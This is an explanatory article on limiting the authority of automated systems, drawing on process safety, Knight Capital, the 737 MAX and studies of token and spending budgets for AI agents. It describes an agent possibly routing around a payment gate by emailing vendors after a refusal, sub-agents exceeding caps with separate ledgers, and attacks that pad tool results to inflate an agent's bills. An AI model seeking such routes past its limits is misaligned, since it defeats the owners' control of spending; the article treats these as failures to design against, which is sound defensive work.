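# Limiting the authority of automated systems: spending limits, interlocks and fail-safe design

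## Authority, hazards and protective layers

Limiting the authority of an automated system means restricting the effects it can have, so that a fault does limited damage. The practice is older than computers. A spring-loaded valve on a boiler opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise, and so keeps the boiler from bursting. Drug pumps, aircraft, stock exchanges and chemical plants all have similar safeguards. Engineers can apply the same thinking to AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as payments, code or databases. Most of the vocabulary comes from process safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants, but the distinction between authority and permission comes from computer security.

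Engineers work to make a system behave correctly, but they also limit the consequences of bad behaviour because, however carefully they work, they cannot certify that nothing can go wrong. IEC 61511-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems in process plants, gives part of the reason (IEC, 2003). Parts wear out at measurable rates, so an engineer can predict how often pressure sensors of a certain make will fail, though not when each one will. Mistakes in the specification, design or software have no such rate, because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. The standard also forbids designers to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years of continuous running), unless they have built the system to the standard's requirements.

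The IEC defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a designer can reduce either. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a thesis on computer security, applies the same split to an organisation's staff. Training and screening lower the chance that an attack succeeds, while limits on authority lower the damage if it does. Miller pictures the risk as a grid. Each row is a person or program, and its height is the chance that somebody could corrupt or confuse it. Each column is an asset, and its width is the damage its abuse would cause. A filled cell marks authority over that asset, and the total filled area represents the total risk. Miller concedes that nobody has the numbers to draw such a grid to scale. But an engineer can remove authority without knowing how likely misbehaviour is, which makes limits attractive wherever that likelihood is unknown.

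### Permission and authority

A permission is an action the rules let a system take directly. Authority is the set of effects the system can cause, directly or through others, and it can be far wider than the system's permissions.

Miller distinguishes permission from authority. Suppose a clerk only has permission to send emails, but the accounts department pays every invoice he forwards without question. The clerk has authority to spend the firm's money, though this would not appear in a list of his permissions. Miller's own example concerns two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file, and Bob only has permission to talk to Alice. Because Alice writes whatever text Bob sends, Bob has authority to write to the file. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

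Authority depends on how each person or program that handles a request behaves, as well as on how permissions are arranged. If the accounts department starts phoning suppliers before paying them, the clerk who forwards invoices has less authority, even though his permissions haven't changed. If the firm instead replaces the department with a script that pays any attachment containing the word "invoice", his authority grows, and so does that of any outsider who can get him to forward an attachment.

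This dependence on behaviour makes authority hard to compute. Miller sorts the possible estimates by how safe they are and how much work they take. Looking up the current permissions is trivial, but it misses every indirect route. Working out the exact authority is intractable, since it depends on what each program will go on to do. A cautious analyst can assume the worst of everybody, so that anyone who can reach Alice can do whatever Alice can. This never overlooks a route, but it treats many harmless arrangements as dangerous. The analyst can also use what she knows about a few of the participants, for instance that the accounts department pays nothing without a matching purchase order. This gives a tighter bound, which holds as long as she is right about those participants.

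Miller points out that a simple program can restrict what a complicated, untrusted one can do. If a complicated system can reach a bank account only through a short program, an engineer needs to understand only that program to know the most the system can spend.

How much authority a task needs also depends on how somebody hands the task over. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The command cp receives two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file that the user might name. With the command cat, the user's command shell opens the two files beforehand and passes on only those. The copy comes out the same, yet cat needs authority over two files and cp needs authority over all of them. (Ordinary operating systems give cat the rest anyway. By the same habit, as Miller and Shapiro complain, a game of Solitaire runs with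 the power to read its user's email.)

### The layers of a chemical plant

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A safeguard, or layer, is anything that prevents a hazard from arising or reduces the harm it does. Process engineers usually draw a plant's safeguards as rings around the process, with ordinary control innermost and the surrounding community's emergency services outermost. IEC (2016) kept the practice of assigning safety functions to layers when it revised the standard.

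A distillation column illustrates how the rings work. In this tall vessel, a heater called the reboiler boils a liquid mixture so that the lighter components rise and leave at the top. In its course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, the consultancy Kenexis describes a faulty control loop that moves a valve towards its closed position while the heater keeps running. Pressure then builds up and can rupture the column.

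The IEC says designers should first make the process itself inherently safe where that is reasonably practicable, and add protective systems where it is not. The simplest measure is to keep less of the dangerous material on site. This limits the possible harm even if instruments fail, because a vessel cannot release more than it holds.

The ordinary control system reads the pressure and adjusts the valves to keep the column in its normal range, correcting everyday disturbances before they become serious. In the Kenexis example, this system is also what fails. IEC warns that part of the control system may itself cause the problem, and it limits the risk reduction that designers can credit to an ordinary control system to less than tenfold.

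The next layer is the alarm and the operator's response to it. The alarm sounds at high pressure, and the operator decides what to do and does it. Dowell, a process safety engineer, complains that analysts often write down only the alarm's tag number, as if the alarm alone gave protection. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) gives "Detect, Decide, Deflect" as the memory aid for an active safeguard, and an alarm only detects. In the Kenexis course, the operator's response counts only if the alarm sounds at a station that is always staffed, procedures and training exist, and about twenty minutes remain before conditions become dangerous.

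The automatic shutdown system acts without waiting for a person. In the Kenexis column, it has three pressure sensors. If two of them read far too high, it closes two valves to cut off the reboiler, and either valve alone is enough to stop the heat. This layer trips the process, meaning it moves the process to a safe state and leaves it there. Designers keep it separate from the ordinary control system so that one broken sensor or computer cannot disable both. Plants also contain equipment that blocks control actions that might start a hazard. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists this as a separate function from detecting and ending a hazard that has begun. A block on the column might keep the heater from starting while the outlet is shut.

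If the pressure still rises, the spring-operated relief valve opens and limits it by venting the column to a flare. This works only if the pipes on either side of the relief valve are clear, and Dowell warns that a single shut valve in that path is enough to prevent it.

The layers described so far try to prevent a release. The containment wall, or dike, holds liquid that has already escaped. According to Dowell, designers typically size it for 110% of the largest vessel inside. Vapour passes over the wall, and if a pipeline keeps feeding an overflowing tank, the wall only gives people time to notice and stop the flow. The outermost layer is emergency response, which consists of evacuating the plant and then warning the community. It moves people away from the release but does not reduce the release itself.

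### What makes a protection layer independent

A plant can have many safeguards and still depend on one of them. Engineers therefore reserve the term "independent protection layer" for a safeguard that works regardless of what caused the hazard or whether other safeguards fail. They use the term in layers of protection analysis, which assigns each independent layer a risk reduction factor, according to the industrial users' association EEMUA. According to the Kenexis course, an independent protection layer must have four properties.

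The layer must be *specific*, meaning that it was designed to prevent the hazard in question. General good practice does not qualify, and the course explicitly excludes training and preventive maintenance.

A protective layer must be *independent* of the event that started the trouble and of the other layers. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note by the consultancy Primatech, explains that if an operator's error starts the event, a safeguard that needs the same operator to correct the problem does not count. The same safeguard may well count when the event has another cause, so an engineer has to establish independence again for each scenario. A common-cause failure is one event or shared weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. In IEC's example, dirt that plugs the relief valves may also plug the sensors of the shutdown system.

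A protective layer must be *dependable*. Engineers measure this by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when it is needed. The Kenexis course sets a minimum of tenfold risk reduction for each layer, so a layer may fail at most once in ten demands. Engineers then multiply these probabilities across layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. The figures often leave out human error. A shutdown system does nothing if a technician has left it in bypass after a test, and Dowell judges that very few existing systems rated above a hundredfold reduction achieve it, because their designers did not deal with such errors. That judgment reflects one practitioner's experience, though the mechanism he describes is hard to dispute.

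Lastly, the layer must be *auditable*, meaning that someone can inspect it, test it at intervals and show from records that it still works. A relief valve that nobody has tested for years may work perfectly, but an analyst has no grounds for counting it as a protective layer.

Primatech reports that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, lists seven attributes of a protective layer, including access security and management of change. These two deserve more attention in software than in physical equipment, because a software limit may be a single number in a settings file that anyone with access can edit.

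### Names for the mechanisms

A *hard limit* is a limit that neither the automated system nor its ordinary operator can exceed. A *soft limit* warns or asks for confirmation, and a person can override it. Many devices have both, with the soft limit set lower.

An *interlock* makes an action impossible unless stated conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven's interlock keeps it from heating while the door is open. A *trip* automatically moves a system to a predefined safe state after it crosses a limit.

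A design is *fail-safe* if a failure, including the loss of power or signal, leads to a safe state. Most automatic shutdown functions have this property, according to Dowell, whereas an alarm that loses power goes silent. Some systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft needs its controls throughout a flight, so designers make them *fail-operational*, able to keep working after a failure. IEC notes that some safe states in chemical plants also depend on continued control of the process.

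A *gate* sits outside the automated system and checks each proposed action separately before it can proceed. A *runtime monitor* is a component that tracks the state of the whole system while the controller runs and intervenes before the system leaves the safe region.

### A purchasing agent with limits

In an invented example, a furniture workshop with a dozen employees uses an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent reads the stock list and staff requests, compares prices, and submits orders to a small payment program. The payment program holds the firm's card details and the agent does not, so the program is a gate that every card payment has to go through.

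The gate applies three rules:

- The vendor must be on a list of approved vendors, or the gate refuses the order.
- An order may not exceed $200.
- The orders of one day may not add up to more than $1,000.

When an order breaks either spending rule, the gate holds it and sends it to the office manager to approve or reject. Both amounts are therefore soft limits, although the agent cannot exceed either on its own. The vendor list is a hard limit because only the firm's owner can change it.

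The agent's training and instructions act as the plant's ordinary control system. They keep purchases sensible on most days, but they are also where a fault is likely to begin. The gate is separate and does not depend on the training or instructions. It checks only for overspending and unknown vendors, so it would let through a $150 order for the wrong varnish.

The agent may also email vendors with questions about stock and delivery. If the firm's bookkeeper pays approved vendors' invoices as they arrive, an email that reads like an order can lead to a delivery and a $4,000 bill, and neither of the gate's spending limits applies. The agent is then in the same position as the clerk, but unlike a valve, an AI agent may look for such a route after a refusal. To bring the agent's authority back to what the gate allows, the firm has to change what the bookkeeper does, for instance by having her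 pay only invoices that carry an order number from the gate.

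## How a spending or rate limit is enforced

The furniture workshop's payment program has to decide whether to allow each order so that spending stays within $1,000 a day. To do this reliably, it should set money aside before the agent spends it and correct the figure afterwards. If it only kept a running total and refused orders once the total reached $1,000, it would exceed the limit in ordinary situations. With the total at $950, for example, it would allow an order for $180 because the total was still below the limit, bringing the day's spending to $1,130. If several orders arrived at nearly the same moment, each might pass the check before the program had added any of the others.

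### Reserve, act and settle

The program keeps a ledger of the cap, the amount already spent, and the amount reserved for orders in progress. For each proposed order it goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the cost, erring on the high side.
2. Check that spent + reserved + estimate does not exceed the cap. If it does, refuse the order or hold it for a person.
3. Add the estimate to the reserved amount.
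4. Place the order.
5. When the bill arrives, add the true cost to the amount spent.
6. Remove the estimate from the reserved amount, which frees whatever the order did not use.

Steps 2 and 3 must be *atomic*, meaning that no other request can read or change the ledger between them. The same goes for steps 5 and 6. If the program removed the reservation before recording the cost, the money would briefly appear available and another order could claim it.

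Suppose the agent has spent $700 today and a $120 order for varnish is in progress. It now requests hinges costing at most $170 including delivery. This would bring the total to $990, so the gate reserves the $170 and places the order. A request for $40 of sandpaper would bring the total to $1,030, so the gate holds it. The hinges turn out to cost $155, which frees $15, but that is still too little for the sandpaper. Then the varnish vendor cancels the order, the gate releases the $120, and the sandpaper can go through.

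The procedure keeps spending within the cap as long as no action costs more than its estimate and every payment goes through the gate. After every reservation, spent + reserved is at most the cap. Settlement then replaces an estimate with a true cost that is no higher, so the sum stays the same or falls.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, built a version of this procedure for AI agents. It limits tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers bill. In their ledger, each token of the budget always sits in exactly one place:

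H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery

H is the cap, S is settled consumption and P covers calls in progress. The other three terms are unspent credit: the amount assigned to subtasks, the amount not yet assigned, and a pool for recovering from failures. A subtask receives its ordinary budget once. If it fails and restarts, it can draw only on the recovery pool, which is never refilled, so an agent cannot get more money by retrying or renaming the task.

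Chen and colleagues also deal with calls with unknown outcomes. If a connection breaks after the workshop's gate has sent a payment, the vendor may or may not have charged the card. A gate that released the reservation and let the agent order again could pay twice. In Chen and colleagues' design, the reservation stays in place until the outcome is established, and the gateway does not blindly resend the request. If a receipt shows a cost above its reservation, the gateway stops the run, and the guarantee no longer covers that run.

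### Costs that nobody knows in advance

A system can check the price of an order for hinges before placing it, but Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that a model call's token consumption becomes known only when the call ends. A monitor that adds up the tokens used so far can therefore stop the next call but not the one in progress. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

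Reserving money before the call closes this gap if the gate can calculate an upper bound on the cost. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) calculates this bound from the length of the request, a safety margin and the maximum answer length that the caller allows. Khan tested the method on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Five existing tools, which either counted calls or checked the cost after each call, exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while Khan's software never did. The runs within each group were almost identical because he had set the model to give its most probable answer each time, so they do not count as 30 independent tests. In a separate test with varied settings, his software kept to the cap in all 160 runs.

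A cautious estimate holds back more money than a call is likely to need. Across 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, and he puts the usual range at four to six times. The median was 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates pulled up the average. Suppose $10 remains and each call costs $1 but needs a reservation of $6. The agent can make five calls, one after another, but the gate blocks the sixth even though $5 is left. An estimator that learns from past calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider for an exact count of the input tokens brought reservations close to the true cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

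Some models also generate hidden reasoning, which the customer pays for but does not see. Khan reports that it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and that the usual limit on answer length does not always cover it. When it does not, the upper bound no longer holds, so the spending limit is not guaranteed. He recommends that operators use the provider's limit on reasoning as the main control and the ledger as a second one.

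The ledger also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported only a fifth of the true cost, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Checking the ledger against the real bill after every three calls cut the average excess to 23%. The workshop has the same reason to compare its payment program's ledger with the card statement.

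### A catalogue of overruns

Khan collected reports of AI agents that overspent, starting from popular agent software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. He kept projects that offered a budget setting or already had a report about excessive cost, and searched their fault reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". He retained 110 of 167 candidates and counted 63 of those as confirmed overruns. The other 47 are mostly requests for budget controls or admissions by developers that such controls were missing. The largest loss, reported by a single user, was about $2,150.

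The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan chose the projects and reports partly for containing them. It also leaves out closed commercial products and anything that firms dealt with privately. Khan acknowledges these limits and claims only that the problem recurs in independently developed software. He adds that he found no case where someone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but users have little reason to report a loss that never happened.

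Even the figure of 63 is approximate. A second person agreed closely with Khan on how to label the reports, but the labels they compared do not exactly match his category of confirmed overruns. The two agreed only moderately on causes. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, and another 11 concern agents that hand work to several sub-agents.

Khan reproduced the sub-agent fault in a small experiment. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each checked the budget, made a call costing 23 units and only then recorded the cost. All three checked while the ledger still showed nothing spent, so they all made their calls and spent 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials. Four versions that reserved the money properly never exceeded the budget in 30 trials each.

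These trials, too, were nearly identical runs, so they show how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice. The successful versions also let different numbers of calls through. When a lock let only one sub-agent use the ledger at a time, one call in three went through, because each call had to reserve 31 of the 60 units. When the program divided the 60 units equally, each sub-agent had 20, too few to make a call. With 100 units, the divided budget let all three calls run.

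A correctly locked counter in an ordinary programming language was as safe as Khan's specialised software. But Khan's is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice, so a programmer cannot build the faulty version by accident. This protection covers only a single running program. Agents on several servers need a shared ledger with atomic updates, which Khan sketches but does not build.

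### Ten agents, ten ledgers

A lock on a ledger doesn't limit total spending if each agent has its own ledger. If the workshop's agent starts ten sub-agents, each with a new ledger and a $1,000 daily cap, together they can spend $10,000 a day without any of them exceeding its cap.

The workshop can make all ten sub-agents use one ledger, or divide the $1,000 among them. Ye and Tan's rule for dividing it is that the sub-agents' budgets may not add up to more than the parent's. An equal split of $100 each is safe, but it is wasteful if one sub-agent needs $300 and the others need nothing. Ye and Tan therefore hold back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, and return unspent money to a common pool when a sub-agent finishes.

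They tested the rule on 50 research tasks, each handled by three agents in turn, and report no violations. That result covers the budgets the program assigned, which it can check by addition. The agent that used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 was in the same experiment. Dividing the budget correctly does not keep agents within it unless each agent also reserves tokens before using them.

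### Per order, per day and in total

The workshop's $200 limit per order keeps a single mistake small, but the agent can repeat the mistake. The daily limit stops the repetition until midnight. A total limit, which the workshop does not have, covers everything the agent spends until a person renews its budget. The table shows what each limit would allow on its own, using $2,500 as an example of a total limit.

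| Limit | Most in any 24 hours | Most over three unnoticed calendar days |
|---|---:|---:|
| $200 per order | no maximum | no maximum |
| $1,000 per calendar day | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $1,000 in any 24 hours | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $2,500 in total | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The agent can reach $2,000 by placing five orders of $200 at 11:58 p.m. and five more at 12:01 a.m. Each order is within the per-order limit and each day's total is within the daily cap, yet the firm has spent twice that cap in three minutes. Every *fixed window*, a period that starts and ends at set times, has this weakness.

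A *rolling window* instead adds up the orders of the preceding 24 hours. At 12:01 a.m. the five earlier orders still count, so the gate holds the next one. The program has to store the time of each order, and staff may find the budget harder to follow because it comes back piece by piece as old orders drop out, rather than all at once at midnight. With a fixed window, the program also needs a rule for orders that it reserves before midnight and settles afterwards. It should charge them to the day of the reservation, since otherwise an agent could use up the next day's budget with orders it started the day before.

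A rolling window does not help if nobody notices the fault, so an agent that buys the wrong materials for three days can still spend $3,000. Only the total limit stops it earlier, but that limit also interrupts an agent that is working well, which must then wait for somebody to renew the budget.

All these limits can fail if the ledger records the wrong amount. Suppose the agent signs up for software at $50 a month with a minimum term of 36 months. The firm now owes $1,800, but a program that looks only at the first payment records $50. The agent could take out twenty such subscriptions in a day and commit the firm to $36,000 without breaking either of the workshop's spending rules. The estimate in step 1 therefore has to be the most the firm could owe under the order, not the first charge to the card. Some contracts, such as those that bill by usage, have no maximum, and the safest rule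 is to send them to a person.

### Slow loops and attacks that run up bills

Many systems limit the number of requests per minute. This protects a server from overload, but it limits spending only if each request also has a maximum cost. At 60 requests a minute and $1 each, an agent can spend $3,600 an hour without breaking the limit.

Ye and Tan describe an engineering team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They cite the case from another source and did not investigate it themselves. The bill averages about $178 an hour, or $3 a minute. If each call cost $1, the agents would have made only about three calls a minute, so a limit of 60 calls a minute would never have stopped them. A daily cap of $500 would have stopped them within about three hours.

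Calls also become more expensive as a loop continues. An agent usually sends the model the whole history of its task with each call, including everything its tools have returned, and the provider charges for that text again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the growth. If the first request contains P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls process

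N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

input tokens. With P at 2,000 and T at 5,000, ten calls process 245,000 tokens, while a hundred calls process almost 25 million. A counter of requests registers a tenfold increase, but the input has grown about a hundredfold. Some providers charge much less for repeated text, which reduces the bill but does not change the pattern.

An attacker who controls a tool the agent already uses, such as a remote search service, can exploit this growth without stealing a password or taking over the agent. The tool returns a plausible answer padded with useless text, along with a suggestion for another query. Zhang and colleagues tried such attacks on six families of models. In the most extreme session, the total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal session.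 Even these small sums can add up for a business that runs thousands of sessions a day.

A spending cap limits the bill, but an attacker can use up the budget to stop the agent from finishing its work. Legitimate tasks can also hit the cap. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents completed 13 of 24 tasks with a fixed cap of ten cents, and 22 when the system authorised further spending as the task progressed. The test used a single model, and the method needs a trustworthy way to measure progress, which is easier to find for a database update than for open-ended research.

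Chen and colleagues found a similar tension when they attacked their own system. When a tool returned a very large result, an agent without their budget controls used 913,000 tokens on average. The controls cut that by 77%, and the success rate fell by only three percentage points. When the attacker instead padded several tool results during a task, the controls saved 23% of tokens at the highest intensity, but the success rate dropped from 57% to 43%. Against false error messages, the controls saved just 5%. The comparison agent had no token budget, so the experiment does not show how much their elaborate design improves on a simple cap.

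### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its trading software kept sending orders after completing the ones it was working on. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called SMARS to divide large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to the market. Feldman's legal summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains what went wrong. The program's old code had a counter that stopped the child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight later moved this counter and never retested the old code. When the firm updated SMARS in 2012, a technician failed to copy the new software to one server, and nobody checked the work.

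The old code was therefore still on that server when the market opened. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, orders eligible for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange triggered the code, and SMARS could no longer detect when it had filled an order. In the terms used here, each parent order was a budget of shares that the faulty server never settled, so its ledger showed the whole order as still open however many shares it traded.

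Knight traded more than 397 million shares and ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted positions, according to the trade publication Advisor.ca. Before trading began, another of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that pointed to the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

Knight lacked an effective limit at the last point before its orders reached the market. A separate program there could have compared the firm's total position with a capital threshold and refused further orders, regardless of why SMARS was sending them. The counter inside SMARS could not serve this purpose because it was part of the program that failed.

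US law already required such a limit. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires their controls to be designed to block orders, before they enter the market, that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself. The rule as adopted by the SEC also required brokers to block orders that appear erroneous, restrict access to their trading systems to authorised persons, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

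Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, concluded that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Adding up exposure across systems also remains difficult. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, reports finding firms that rely on several stand-alone controls without considering them together. The same problem would arise if ten sub-agents each kept a separate ledger.

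### Caps in the wallet, the card or the mandate

A firm can influence its AI agent by telling it not to spend more than $1,000 a day, but the agent may still exceed that limit. In an experiment on 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan gave agents a budget of 50,000 tokens, regular reminders of how much remained, and at most three rounds of revision. These agents used 90% fewer tokens than agents that had no budget or reminders and could revise up to six times. They used only about 3,500 tokens on average, so the token cap can rarely have stopped them, and most of the reduction must have come from the reminders and the limit on revisions. Ye and Tan treat reminders as a soft control because models often exceed budgets given as instructions. For a hard limit, they rely on a monitor outside the model.

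Payment systems for agents also enforce the limit outside the model, in one of several places. The simplest is a prepaid wallet, whose balance caps the agent's total spending. Khan describes a payment service called ATXP, which rejects an agent's requests once its wallet is empty. A person then has to add money before the agent can continue. However, a request already in progress can cost more than the remaining balance.

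The bank or company that issues a payment card enforces its limit. A firm can give its agent a virtual card, which is a card number with no physical card, and set limits on amounts and types of vendor. Card payments already follow the reserve-and-settle procedure. The issuer authorises an amount and holds it, and the vendor later collects the actual price. Some payments can exceed the amount held, as when a restaurant adds a tip.

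A payment mandate attaches the limit to a particular purchase. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a user can digitally sign a statement of what the agent may buy, at what price and until when. The agent cannot raise the price without invalidating the signature. In the same month, Stripe, a payment company, introduced payment tokens that work for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A signature alone does not prevent an agent from reusing a mandate. If an agent could present a $200 mandate to ten shops, it could spend $2,000, so somebody has to record what the agent has already spent under each mandate.

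Model providers and cloud companies offer similar limits on their own bills. Khan considers these stronger than any limit in the customer's software, because a fault in that software cannot bypass them. However, a provider can cap only the total an account spends with it. It cannot divide that total among the agents in a session or count what they spend elsewhere.

The workshop would soon run into this problem. Its card issuer could enforce a limit of $1,000 a day and its model provider another $100, while the bookkeeper kept paying invoices from the bank account. None of these companies has a record of the others' payments. To limit the agent's total cost, the workshop has to bring all three into one ledger or set separate caps whose sum it can afford to lose.

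## How a limit is sized, overridden and raised

A lower daily cap reduces what the furniture workshop can lose when its purchasing agent misbehaves, but it also blocks more of the orders that the workshop needs. To choose a cap, the owner can put both costs on the same scale:

yearly cost = faults × loss at the limit + legitimate orders blocked × cost of each block

Suppose the agent has two faults a year, and each one spends the full daily cap before anyone notices. Each blocked order costs $15, mostly in the office manager's time. The owner counts how many of last year's legitimate orders each of three possible caps would have blocked.

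| Daily cap | Loss from two faults | Legitimate orders blocked | Cost of blocks | Yearly cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $200 | $400 | 400 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 40 | $600 | $2,600 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 2 | $30 | $10,030 |

The $1,000 cap is the cheapest of the three. Raising the cap from $200 to $1,000 adds $1,600 in losses from faults but cuts the cost of blocked orders by $5,400. Raising it again to $5,000 adds $8,000 in losses from faults and saves only $570, because the workshop rarely needs to spend more than $1,000 in a day.

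The owner can count blocked orders but has to guess how often a new agent will go wrong. A rough guess is enough here because, with the other figures unchanged, the $1,000 cap remains the cheapest of the three at any rate between about one fault in seven years and almost seven faults a year. But if the manager could clear a held order on her phone for $3, the $200 cap would become the cheapest, at $1,600 a year.

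The formula also assumes that somebody notices each fault within a day. If faults last three days, each costs three times the cap, and the yearly cost of the $1,000 cap rises to $6,600. Losing $50,000 once in ten years has the same average yearly cost as losing $5,000 every year, but the single large loss might close the workshop. The owner should therefore rule out any cap whose worst loss the firm could not survive, then look for the cheapest of the rest.

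Hospitals also test limits against past mistakes. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes this method for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. The researchers built test cases from errors that staff of a neonatal intensive care unit had reported, 21 of which involved a wrong infusion rate. Some cases had rates two, five or ten times too high, and others had the rates of two drugs mixed up. The researchers then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, to see how the proposed limits performed.

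The workshop could test its limits in the same way. If it usually buys one $18 tin of varnish and the agent orders ten, the $180 bill is below the $200 limit per order. A limit of three times the usual quantity of each item would catch this mistake.

### Limited control authority in aircraft

In aviation, a system's control authority is how far and how fast it can move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Designers can give an automatic system only a small part of the available movement. Suppose a surface can move 20 degrees in either direction, and the automatic system can command only 2. If the system fails and pushes the surface as far as it can the wrong way, the pilot still has 18 degrees to counter it. Limiting how fast the system can move the surface gives the pilot time to notice the failure. As with a spending cap, a limit that is too tight keeps the system from doing its job.

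The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control computer. If the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle while the pilots are flying by hand, MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilots raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface at the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser tilts too far, the elevator can no longer compensate.

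During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a press report on the findings of Indonesian accident investigators. The investigators concluded that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes the technical purpose of the change in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing first wrote the software for tight turns at high speed and then modified it for low speeds. Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect.

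The 2.5-degree limit applied only to each activation. According to the FAA (2020), each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of where it already was. If the pilots pressed the electric trim switch on the control column to move the stabiliser back, even briefly, MCAS reset when they released it. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. If a pilot reversed half a degree after each full activation, each cycle would move the stabiliser another 2 degrees in the wrong direction, until it reached the end of its travel. The workshop would have the same problem if it limited each order to $200 but had no daily cap.

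MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wing, so one wrong reading could start this cycle. This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing did not fully reassess MCAS after enlarging its authority, partly because it had classed an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously under this rating. According to AirlineRatings, the rating also meant that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement in a simulator or look at repeated false activations.

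The rating in turn depended on how quickly Boeing expected pilots to react. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as catastrophic if pilots need at least ten seconds to counter them. Boeing decided that pilots could respond to this one in four seconds or less. Nobody told the FAA about relevant early simulator trials, and Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the updated software. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) points out that the Lion Air pilots did not know MCAS existed.

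The certification rules made such an omission easier. For a new version of an existing aircraft, they require the manufacturer to assess the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. JATR found that this works for separate changes but does not adequately cover their cumulative effects or how systems and pilots interact. The panel also found that Boeing did not fully describe when MCAS activated or how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

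Boeing's redesign of MCAS compares two angle-of-attack sensors and allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too steep. MCAS also now stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft in the current conditions. Because this limit is based on what the pilots need to recover, it still protects them if the stabiliser is already out of position when MCAS starts. The FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

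### Hard and soft limits in infusion pumps

Many hospitals use infusion pumps with a drug library, which lists the usual doses and the soft and hard limits for each drug. At a hard limit, the nurse has to change the dose, cancel the infusion or leave the drug library.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode an average of 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts warning of a large change from the current rate. Hard limits caused about one alert in thirteen, but accounted for 68% of the cases in which staff reprogrammed an infusion after an alert. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

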